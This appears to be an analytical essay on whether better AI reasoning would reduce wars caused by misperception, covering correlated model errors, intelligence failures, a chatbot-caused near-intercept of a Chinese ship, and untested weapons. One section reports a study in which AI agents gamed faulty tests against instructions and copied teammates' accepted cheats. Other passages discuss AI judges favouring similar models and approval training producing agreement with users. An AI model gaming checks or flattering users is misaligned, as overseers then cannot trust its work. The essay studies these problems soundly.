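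Each program cooperates when the number it receives is no higher than a threshold its owner has chosen. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the programs always cooperate and get 3 each. Suppose A's owner tries to cheat by lowering A's threshold to 0.9. The gap of 0.1 raises the number each program receives, so A defects 20 percent of the time and B defects 10 percent of the time. On average, A gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from B's, which leaves it with 2.9.

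Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable number measuring how similar two programs are can support every outcome that full access to each other's code would support. Both sides have to trust the number. Programs that began with random settings generally learned to defect, and reached partial cooperation only after special training.

Kundu and colleagues ran a comparable test on nine language models, telling each one how similar its counterpart was. Most defected at 0 percent similarity. Six of the nine cooperated more as the figure rose, and were always cooperating by 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of runs at 80 percent similarity and in none at 100 percent. Each rate comes from only ten runs.

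GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason that its choice could not affect its counterpart's, so it might as well defect. This is the view of causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory holds that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. On this view, two drivers in Chicken who were sure they would choose alike would both swerve, because otherwise both would drive straight and crash. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, so this kind of cooperation may become more common. Reasoning this way could also make models easier to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models in the experiment responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and a rival that planned to defect would have good reason to fake a high score.

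### Whether more capable models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. Their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
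|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed with each other more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the statistical model implies that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average would share a wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average ones. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy had a smaller effect, about 5 points, while a shared company added about 7 and a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) about 8.

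*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they instead match in this way on 91 percent, halfway between 82 and 100, an older measure gives them a score of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models give to each answer.

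They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. The trend was stronger among models that had also been trained to follow instructions. Limited evidence on Mamba, a different kind of network, suggested that changing the design might not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied.

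Strong models may make similar mistakes because they fail only on the hardest questions, where one wrong answer may seem especially plausible. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so this probably explains little of the trend. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. The models in this study date from around 2024, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from judging whether an army is about to attack. Still, the evidence gives little reason to expect that more capable systems will naturally make different mistakes.

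### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two systems check whether a radar track shows a missile, and each is wrong 1 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent, of cases. Correlated error makes this more common. Write e for the error rate of each system and r for the correlation between their mistakes. The chance that both are wrong is then

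e² + r × e × (1 − e).

If the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about 0.5 percent of cases. The second system would catch only about half of the first one's mistakes, while an independent system would catch 99 percent.

Replacing both checkers with better ones can make the pair less reliable. Suppose the old systems are each wrong 1 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, and the new ones are each wrong 0.5 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5. Each new system makes half as many mistakes, but the chance that both are wrong rises from 0.11 to 0.25 percent.

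Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67 percent of those from a Llama model. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the related model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

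### The same correlation between rivals

Shared errors do the most harm when one side relies on several systems to check each other. Between rivals, they can make peace easier by narrowing the gap between the two estimates. In the original dispute over a prize worth 100, a deal is impossible if A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that same chance by more than 0.2. Suppose A's true chance is 0.6, and each estimate is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.15. The table compares these rivals with the two radar checkers.

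| Correlation between errors | Chance that both checkers are wrong | Chance that the rivals have no possible deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Two rivals that buy the same system might therefore fight less often, even if the system's assessments of war are poor. The benefit depends on the evidence each side gives its system. If A's copy has information about a secret weapon and B's does not, the two systems' estimates will differ, however closely related the systems are.

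Correlation is dangerous again when both sides misread the same outside event. Suppose a third country launches a weather rocket, and each side's system has a 1 percent chance of mistaking such a launch for an attack by the other. Over 10,000 launches, two independent systems would produce false alarms on about 199, and both would raise the alarm on only one of these. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would produce false alarms on about 150 launches, but both would raise the alarm on about 50 of these. If only one side is alarmed, the other can stay calm and explain, but if both are, each sees the other preparing to fight and may take this as proof that it was right.

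An enemy can also look for inputs that fool both systems. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues as evidence that models from different companies are vulnerable to similar attacks. If the two radar checkers made independent mistakes, an enemy testing random inputs would have to try about 10,000 to find one that fooled both. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 200. Attacks don't always carry over from one system to another, as KataGo's attacker showed, but a forger who practises on a public system is more likely to succeed if that system is closely related to the target.

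### Mistakes that spread by contact

Systems can also make the same mistake because one copies another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed, and the instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it.

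When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

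Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after a second.

These agents broke a rule rather than forming a false belief about a rival, and seeing how to pass the test gave them a method they might not have found alone. A mistaken intelligence assessment might spread in a similar way if AI analysts treated each other's accepted reports as established, but the experiments did not test that. The shared record could help rivals achieve common knowledge, but a false entry in it would reach both of them.

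The effects of contact and shared origin can be hard to separate. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. Whether an agent copies a teammate therefore seems to depend partly on how its developer trained it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. But the agents probably would not have found the board if they had not already been looking for ways to cheat.

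The two kinds of shared error need different remedies. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. Restarting a system can remove much of what it picked up from others, and having each checker give its verdict before seeing the others' would stop them from copying each other. Neither step would correct a mistake that both systems learned in training. To catch that, a government would need a checker with a different background, or evidence that does not pass through either system.

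## Intelligence failures by well-resourced states

Large states have tried for decades to check their assessments of rivals by running several intelligence agencies side by side, employing thousands of trained analysts, and drawing on satellites, intercepted messages and spies. There is no comparable record for AI systems that assess real rivals, so these agencies are the closest evidence on how well a very capable analyst can judge a counterpart that may not want to be understood, and some of their mistakes have been enormous.

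### Four wrong estimates

On 5 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence rated the chance of war as low. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon. Egyptian troops had massed along the Suez Canal, King Hussein of Jordan had warned Israel's prime minister in late September, and the Soviet Union had begun flying its advisers' families home. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed the officers' faith in what they called "the concept", the belief that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Good sources had once supported this belief, but in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight for limited aims with the weapons he had. Israeli analysts mistook the troops at the canal for an exercise, as Egypt intended.

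In spring 1973, the Israeli army's chief of staff ordered costly preparations for an attack that never came, while the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had called the danger low. Zeira therefore had the better record by October, which made it easier for Israel to misjudge the threat when he was wrong.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991. The agencies had little fresh evidence because United Nations inspectors had left in 1998. Much of the claim about biological weapons came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about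 these weapons. Analysts had assumed from the start that Iraq was hiding something, and had in effect required proof that it was not. They had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war and did not want to do so again.

In 2022, American intelligence agencies foresaw that Russia would invade Ukraine, and the US government published much of what it knew. French military intelligence thought an invasion unlikely. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, later explained that his services had expected that conquering Ukraine would harm Russia so much that it would choose another option. They were right about the harm, but President Vladimir Putin did not foresee it.

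When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate that March that he had questioned Ukrainians' will to fight, and called this "a bad assessment on my part". Moscow misjudged the resistance even more badly. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, later reported that Russia had planned to complete its invasion in ten days. Russia has published no inquiry, so the reasons for its misjudgment are uncertain, but press accounts describe a security service that told Putin what he hoped to hear.

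On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the attack plan more than a year earlier and thought it beyond Hamas's abilities. The military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that officers had long believed Hamas did not want a full-scale war. The worst they expected was an assault at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 attack routes. The night before, officers noticed that Hamas fighters had activated Israeli SIM cards. Hamas had done this before without attacking, and commanders decided against a general alert. An outside panel of former senior officers concluded in November 2025 that the military had failed to give warning despite having exceptionally good intelligence.

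These failures left different amounts of room for improvement:

| Estimate | Conclusion at the time | What a better reasoner might have concluded from the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | War is unlikely | War is likely enough to call up the reserves |
| United States on Iraq, 2002 | Iraq has banned weapons | Iraq probably has them, but the evidence is thin |
| United States on Ukraine, 2022 | Russia will invade and win quickly | Russia will invade, and nobody can say how long Ukraine will hold |
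| Israel, 2023 | Hamas neither wants a large attack nor could carry one out | Hamas may be preparing the attack in its plan |

The last column benefits from hindsight, which makes the right answers look easier than they were.

### Why some scholars think failures are inevitable

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of a surprise attack. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack of December 1941, so officials knew a great deal about Japan. But officials struggled to tell signals, the clues that pointed to Pearl Harbor, from noise, the much larger number of clues that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Some evidence, for example, suggested that Japan might attack South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. It became clear which clues mattered only after the attack.

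Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a week. Ten of them are real signs of a coming attack, and 1 percent of the rest look just as alarming. Analysts face about 110 alarming reports, 10 of them real. If a better system cut the lookalikes to 0.1 percent of the other reports, about half of the alarming reports would be real. Collecting twice as many reports of the same quality would leave the proportion unchanged.

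The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978) that evidence about a rival is usually ambiguous, so analysts have to fill the gaps with assumptions. An assumption that has worked for years will mislead them when the rival does something new. The obvious remedies also have drawbacks. Analysts who always assume the worst raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening, and the precautions may provoke the rival. An official devil's advocate soon loses influence because colleagues know the role requires objecting. Betts also thought that in the best-known cases, the leaders who used intelligence had made the crucial mistakes more often than the people who collected or analysed it.

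Betts's argument that intelligence failures are inevitable is a persuasive reason not to expect perfection, but it does not establish how often they must happen. Some failures would still be inevitable if agencies failed a tenth as often, but that reduction would satisfy most optimists about AI.

Robert Jervis examined the Iraq estimate in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) and found a lot of bad reasoning. Analysts had barely considered other explanations for Iraq's behaviour, and had seldom asked what evidence they should have seen if the weapons existed. But he concluded that better analysis would mainly have made them less certain, and that they would still have thought Iraq probably had weapons, because that was the most plausible reading of what they knew.

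Part of that reading resembles the unraveling argument, in which an observer treats silence as an admission. It seemed that if Iraq had nothing to hide, Saddam Hussein would have let inspectors see everything and saved his government. According to the American inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion, one reason he did not was that he also wanted to deter Iran, which was easier if Iran thought he might still have the weapons. This motive made his secrecy weaker evidence that he had them.

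### The record of ordinary forecasts

People study these four cases because they went badly, so the cases cannot show how often intelligence goes wrong. If a perfectly calibrated agency gives each of 50 possible attacks a 10 percent chance, about five will happen, and historians will study those five. Successful warnings are also harder to identify. If a country mobilises and its rival then calls off an attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt had planned to attack in the spring of 1973.

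A fairer test is to score all of an agency's forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian government unit had made over about six years. In one example, which Mandel later described in the magazine Policy Options, analysts judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The study counted "very unlikely" as a 1 in 10 chance.

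Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian analysts' forecasts had good calibration and good discrimination, which means that the analysts gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Calibration alone would be less impressive, because if wars begin in 2 percent of six-month periods, an analyst who always says "2 percent" is perfectly calibrated but tells the government nothing new. When the analysts erred, they were usually too cautious, so events they called likely happened more often than their words implied.

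*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a larger follow-up by the same researchers, reached much the same result. However, only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts it examined used words such as "likely" that the researchers could turn into numbers, so the accuracy of the other 44 percent is unknown.

Analysts can also score well overall while doing poorly on the questions that matter most here. Suppose they answer 1,000 questions, of which 980 are routine and 20 concern an attack that a rival is trying to conceal. If they get 95 percent of the routine questions right, or 931, they score 93.1 percent overall even if they get all 20 questions about the attack wrong.

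| Right answers on the 20 concealed attacks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 95.1% |
| 10 | 94.1% |
| 0 | 93.1% |

An agency that missed every concealed attack would score only two points lower than one that caught them all. Canada was also not involved in many of the events its analysts forecast, so the countries that were had less reason to mislead it than Egypt had to mislead Israel. The studies are good evidence that professionals can judge foreign politics well, but much weaker evidence about surprise attacks.

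Research on individual forecasters more directly supports the idea that better reasoning helps. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone et al., 2015) studied a two-year tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The best forecasters tended to be more open-minded and to revise their estimates more often, habits that Israel's analysts lacked in 1973.

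### A Chinese ship in the spring of 2026

Unlike the four earlier cases, which began with people's own judgements, a more recent near miss began with a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

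The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which the analyst entered into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

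U.S. commanders treated an intelligence report containing a chatbot's mistake like any other and began preparing to intercept a Chinese ship. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that military aircraft were already in the air and that, according to two of CNN's four sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the mistake and called off the intercept, and the ship continued its voyage. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

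This account rests on four people whom CNN did not name, and retellings would not make it more certain because they all go back to the same story. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials eventually found the error. These gaps matter because the chatbot may have mistaken ordinary machine parts for centrifuge parts, as a human might, or it may have invented the cargo, which would be a stranger error. The remark about a war is also one person's opinion. A boarding would very probably have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but China might have stopped at protests.

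The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request either. In the state-run Global Times, Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) quoted a Fudan University scholar who blamed the incident on putting speed ahead of verification.

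On 21 September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. The senators relied on public reports, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that their material does not independently establish what happened.

On 28 February 2026, an American strike in Minab, Iran, hit a girls' school and reportedly killed at least 175 people. The AI targeting platform used in the strike had reportedly relied on outdated map data. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites press reports that an analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site no longer looked like a naval facility. If that is right, the military had the correct information for more than six years, but it never reached the people choosing targets. A system given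 only the old records could not have determined that a school stood there, although it could have flagged that the records were old.

### Trusting a polished report

Keating regards the ship incident as a textbook example of automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system's output and overlook problems it has not flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers had always failed to explain where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of the evidence behind it.

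The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An analyst who is unsure often writes a hesitant or patchy report, so readers know to be careful. Because an AI can present a guess in the same format and fluent style as a well-supported finding, commanders lost this clue, which they may not have known they were using.

Better AI should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it may also make people check less. Suppose a system gets 10 percent of its reports wrong, and people check every report and catch 90 percent of the mistakes. One report in 100 then reaches commanders with an undetected error. A new system gets only 2 percent wrong, so people trust it more and check one report in five. They now catch only 18 percent of its mistakes, and about 1.6 reports in 100 reach commanders with an undetected error. To let fewer errors through than before, they would have to check at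 least 56 percent of the new system's reports.

The Pentagon does not seem well prepared to keep up such checks. Schuler repeats CNN's finding that military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

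### Which causes better reasoning would remove

| Cause | Example | Likely effect of better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assumptions | Israel's "concept" in 1973 | Large reduction |
| Overload | Pearl Harbor in 1941 | Large reduction |
| Deception | Egypt's supposed exercise | Depends on whether the deceiver improves too |
| Ambiguous evidence | Iraq's partial cooperation with inspectors | More honest doubt, but perhaps the same best guess |
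| Plans that change late | The hour of the 1973 attack | None until the rival has decided |
| Pressure from leaders | Russia in 2022 | Little, unless leaders want the truth |
| Fatigue from false alarms | Israel in 1973 and 2023 | Some, if there are fewer false alarms |
| Overtrust in machines | The Chinese ship | Fewer errors to trust, but more trust |

The optimists' case is strongest for intelligence failures caused by fixed assumptions. An AI analyst could keep a list of the assumptions behind each estimate and recalculate the chance of war every hour without trying to defend its earlier estimates. It could also report that chance as a number, so that leaders would not have to interpret vague phrases. In 1961, military advisers who thought an American-backed landing in Cuba had about a 30 percent chance of success wrote that it had a "fair chance", which President Kennedy took to mean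 that the odds were good.

Late changes of plan are much harder to forecast. Hours before Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, an Egyptian source told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that war would begin at sunset that day. This was exceptionally good intelligence, but the attack came several hours before sunset. Egypt and Syria had settled on the hour only a few days before, so any forecast of it made a month earlier would have been a guess.

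Leaders can tire of warnings even when every warning is sensible. Suppose a surprise attack on an unprepared army would do a country 50 times as much harm as calling up its reserves, and the call-up would prevent all of that harm. The country should then call up its reserves whenever the chance of attack is above 2 percent. If an AI correctly reports a 5 percent chance on 20 separate occasions, leaders should act every time, and about 19 of the 20 call-ups will look like mistakes. Improving the AI helps only if it can then distinguish the one dangerous occasion from the rest. Otherwise, leaders have to keep following advice that repeatedly seems wrong, as Israel's chief of staff seemed to have been in the spring of 1973.

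Pressure from leaders might affect AI systems too. An AI has no career to protect, but developers often train models on people's approval, which can teach a model to agree with its user. A leader who dislikes an answer can also rephrase the question until the system gives one they prefer. It is hard to say how much such pressure affects even human analysts. The 2005 commission found no evidence that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions about Iraq, but thought that the atmosphere had discouraged doubt.

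### How far states resemble AI systems

An intelligence agency's thousands of employees can gather much more evidence than one person can, but the agency may not be much better at thinking about it. A few senior people settle the final estimate, and they have ordinary memories and reputations to protect. Israel's intelligence failures in 1973 and 2023 happened mostly at that stage, after the evidence had arrived. In July 2023, according to the New York Times, an Israeli analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely followed an attack plan Israel had obtained, and a colonel dismissed the idea. A single AI system that had read both the plan and the account of the exercise might have given the match more weight. The two cases are therefore weaker evidence for scepticism about AI than they first appear.

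The Iraq estimate supports doubts that more capable AI would end conflict caused by misperception, at least on Jervis's reading, because better reasoning would not have changed the analysts' best guess. Ukraine supports these doubts for a different reason, which is that an analyst could predict the invasion only by seeing that Putin was badly informed. The French went wrong by assuming he had an accurate view of the costs. Even an AI that reasons very well will need to allow for poor reasoning by the other side.

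The 2023 attack also shows that a large advantage in resources is not enough to prevent an intelligence failure. Israel had far more money, technology and trained analysts than Hamas. That advantage probably made the attack harder to imagine, since officers had good reason to think Hamas was too weak to carry it out.

AI could make matters worse in one respect. In 2002, American agencies disagreed about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most analysts thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they suited ordinary rockets. Their dissent did not change the main conclusion of the intelligence estimate, but it was included. If every agency asked the same model, or several closely related models, there might be no dissent to include.

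Researchers could test the comparison by giving AI systems the secret files from past crises, up to the day before each one ended, and asking for probabilities. Famous crises would be useless because their outcomes are in the models' training data. The test would need files from obscure or very recent crises, which only governments have. It would also need to include the many crises in which nothing happened, since a system that always predicted war would score perfectly on the four cases people remember.

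## Untested weapons and situations without precedent

While better reasoning gets more out of existing evidence, it does not produce missing observations. An AI system can learn from old intelligence files how often massed troops lead to war, because troops have massed on many borders, but those files contain no record of how a weapon performs if nobody has ever fired one.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can estimate the odds from many similar cases, from uncertainty, where there are no comparable cases. An insurer with a million houses on its books is dealing with risk, but a government about to use a kind of weapon that has never been used in war has no earlier cases from which to estimate the odds.

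A perfect reasoner could still calculate from physics whether a missile carries enough fuel, simulate the flight, and look up how often other new missiles failed in their first year. It could then give a wide range instead of a confident number. If both sides put the missile's reliability between 10 and 90 percent, with an average of 50, they agree and can find a deal. But when data are scarce, the average depends mostly on each side's starting assumptions, which may differ.

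Suppose A will win a war against B over a prize worth 100 only if A's new weapon works. War costs each side 10, so no deal is possible if their estimates of the chance that the weapon works differ by more than 0.2. A starts out as confident as if it had seen the weapon work in 8 of 10 trials, and B as if it had seen it work in 2 of 10. Both then watch the same tests, half of which succeed, and update perfectly.

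| Tests that both sides watch | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Neither side makes a mistake in any row, but they need 20 shared tests before any deal becomes possible. (Aumann's theorem does not apply, because it assumes that both start with the same probabilities.)

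### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo. Its secret magnetic exploder was designed to sense a ship's magnetic field and detonate beneath the keel, where an explosion does the most damage. According to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance declared the design a success after two live shots, one of which failed. Someone who knew only those two results could say no more than that, with 90 percent confidence, the exploder worked between 14 and 86 percent of the time.

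Cox (2017) explains in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, partly because each one cost about $160,000 in today's money. Its practice torpedoes carried a camera in place of the magnetic sensor. Testers counted a run as a success if the torpedo passed under the target, so a torpedo that ran too deep would easily pass.

In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending Luzon fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships. The Mark 14 torpedo had three main faults, which hid one another. It ran about ten feet too deep. When crews corrected for that, more torpedoes exploded early, partly because the Earth's magnetic field varies from place to place. After the Navy switched off the magnetic exploder in June 1943, crews found that the ordinary contact exploder often failed when a torpedo hit a ship squarely. Finding and fixing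 all three faults took 21 months.

Missing data explains only part of the delay. Weapons and Warfare reports that the Navy's tests in October 1941 suggested the torpedo ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. Physicists already knew that the Earth's magnetic field varies. Matthews also quotes a documentary saying that Albert Einstein, whom the bureau had consulted, quickly worked out that the firing pin was bending on impact. A capable AI with the torpedo's drawings might have found at least two of the faults without a live shot.

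By June 1942, U.S. submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the crews for the misses, and poor aim would have caused many of the same misses. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood then ordered test shots at a fishing net, which showed that the torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep. The bureau ridiculed the result but accepted it in August, after Lockwood had repeated the test and the bureau had run its own. The tests settled the question because, unlike the combat shots, they measured depth separately from aim and other possible causes of a miss.

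Japan tested its torpedoes on real ships. In 1940 a source in Tokyo told the American naval attaché about the new Type 93, which had a longer range and a larger warhead than any other known torpedo. The bureau dismissed the report because it did not believe Japan could be ahead. The United States therefore overrated its own torpedoes and underrated Japan's. Japan started the war, so these mistakes probably led to the loss of ships and crews without affecting whether there was a war.

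### Expectations of quick offensives in 1914

Before 1914, European commanders had conflicting evidence from recent wars about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Prussia had used railways to beat France quickly in 1870. In the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, trenches and rapid-firing guns had helped defenders inflict heavy losses. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that Europe's armies largely ignored the later wars and convinced themselves that attackers would win quickly.

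Some of their reasoning was bad. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that faster-firing guns favoured the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and they have to cross open ground. If that takes five minutes and one in 100 of the defenders' bullets hits someone, the attackers lose about 50 men at the slower rate and about 500 at the faster one.

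A mistake like Foch's can cause a war even when both sides make it. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. If both think that whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time, each expects 60 from striking first. No division of 100 gives both of them 60, so no deal will hold. If both knew that the first attacker wins only 40 percent of the time, each would expect 30 from striking first, and many divisions would give both sides more than that. Rivals that make the same error about who is stronger can still reach a deal, but a shared error about the value of striking first may make any deal impossible.

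Historians dispute how many leaders expected a short war. In *The New History of World War I* (2007), Keir Lieber argues that German leaders knew the war would probably be long and bloody and provoked it anyway to dominate Europe. Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, calls the "short war illusion" a myth that recent research has overturned, but quotes the historian Jean-Jacques Becker, who wrote that every army planned for a rapid war with one or two decisive battles. Both claims could be true if planners prepared for a short war because they saw no way to win a long one. If Lieber is right, better forecasts of the fighting would not have stopped Germany.

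### The 2026 air campaign against Iran

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon used an AI platform, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons during the American air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. In an Air Force targeting exercise that January, according to Common Dreams, an AI system worked over 100 times faster than people and scored 97 percent for "tactical viability", while people scored 48 percent.

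The defence analyst John Arquilla judged the American air campaign against Iran a failure in *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (April 2026), and argued this at greater length in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. He argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war by itself. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany, and still lost the war. Arquilla thinks AI did not change this, because the attacks failed to make Iran's government give in.

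Other assessments are more mixed. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* calls the campaign tactically impressive but notes that the Strait of Hormuz was closed and Iran was retaliating across the region. More than three months in, the moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* described something like a ceasefire that was continually being tested. A guest commentary from RUSI puts more blame on improvised lines of authority, and contrasts the campaign with an earlier strike whose active phase took less than an hour.

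The January exercise could test whether a plan would work against its targets, but not whether destroying them would make Tehran concede. To judge that, planners had a long and mostly discouraging record of earlier bombing campaigns, and had to decide whether it still applied to bombing with AI. Arquilla writes that Air Force generals told him they hoped AI would solve this old problem. A good reasoner would probably still have relied mostly on the record, since faster and more accurate targeting doesn't obviously change how a government responds to bombs. Still, one campaign isn't enough to separate the effect of the AI from that of the strategy. In *War at the speed of AI*, David relays reports that Anthropic's Claude ran battle simulations during the strikes. Without seeing those simulations, outsiders can't tell whether they were wrong about Iran or people ignored them.

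### What fighting reveals

Blainey thought wars end when fighting has brought the two sides to agree about their relative strength. Later models show how fighting could do this. In a 2003 model by Slantchev, each side learns from its opponent's offers and from battles, which are much harder to fake than offers. In a 2004 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, one side improves its offers as the war continues, because an opponent that keeps fighting is more likely to be strong.

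Battles can quickly reveal how strong an opponent is. Suppose A wins 70 percent of its battles if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak, and B starts out thinking the two equally likely. Once A has won three more battles than it has lost, B should be about 93 percent sure that A is strong.

Tests could sometimes provide this information with far fewer losses than combat, as Lockwood's net did. But a test can prevent a war only if both sides see the result and accept that it resembles real use, and a side that shows what its weapon can do may lose the benefit of surprise. If they simulate a war instead, the two sides must also agree on the inputs. A French general in 1914 would have insisted on giving attackers a large advantage for morale. AI could help by finding the few inputs that determine the result, so that the sides could measure those together.

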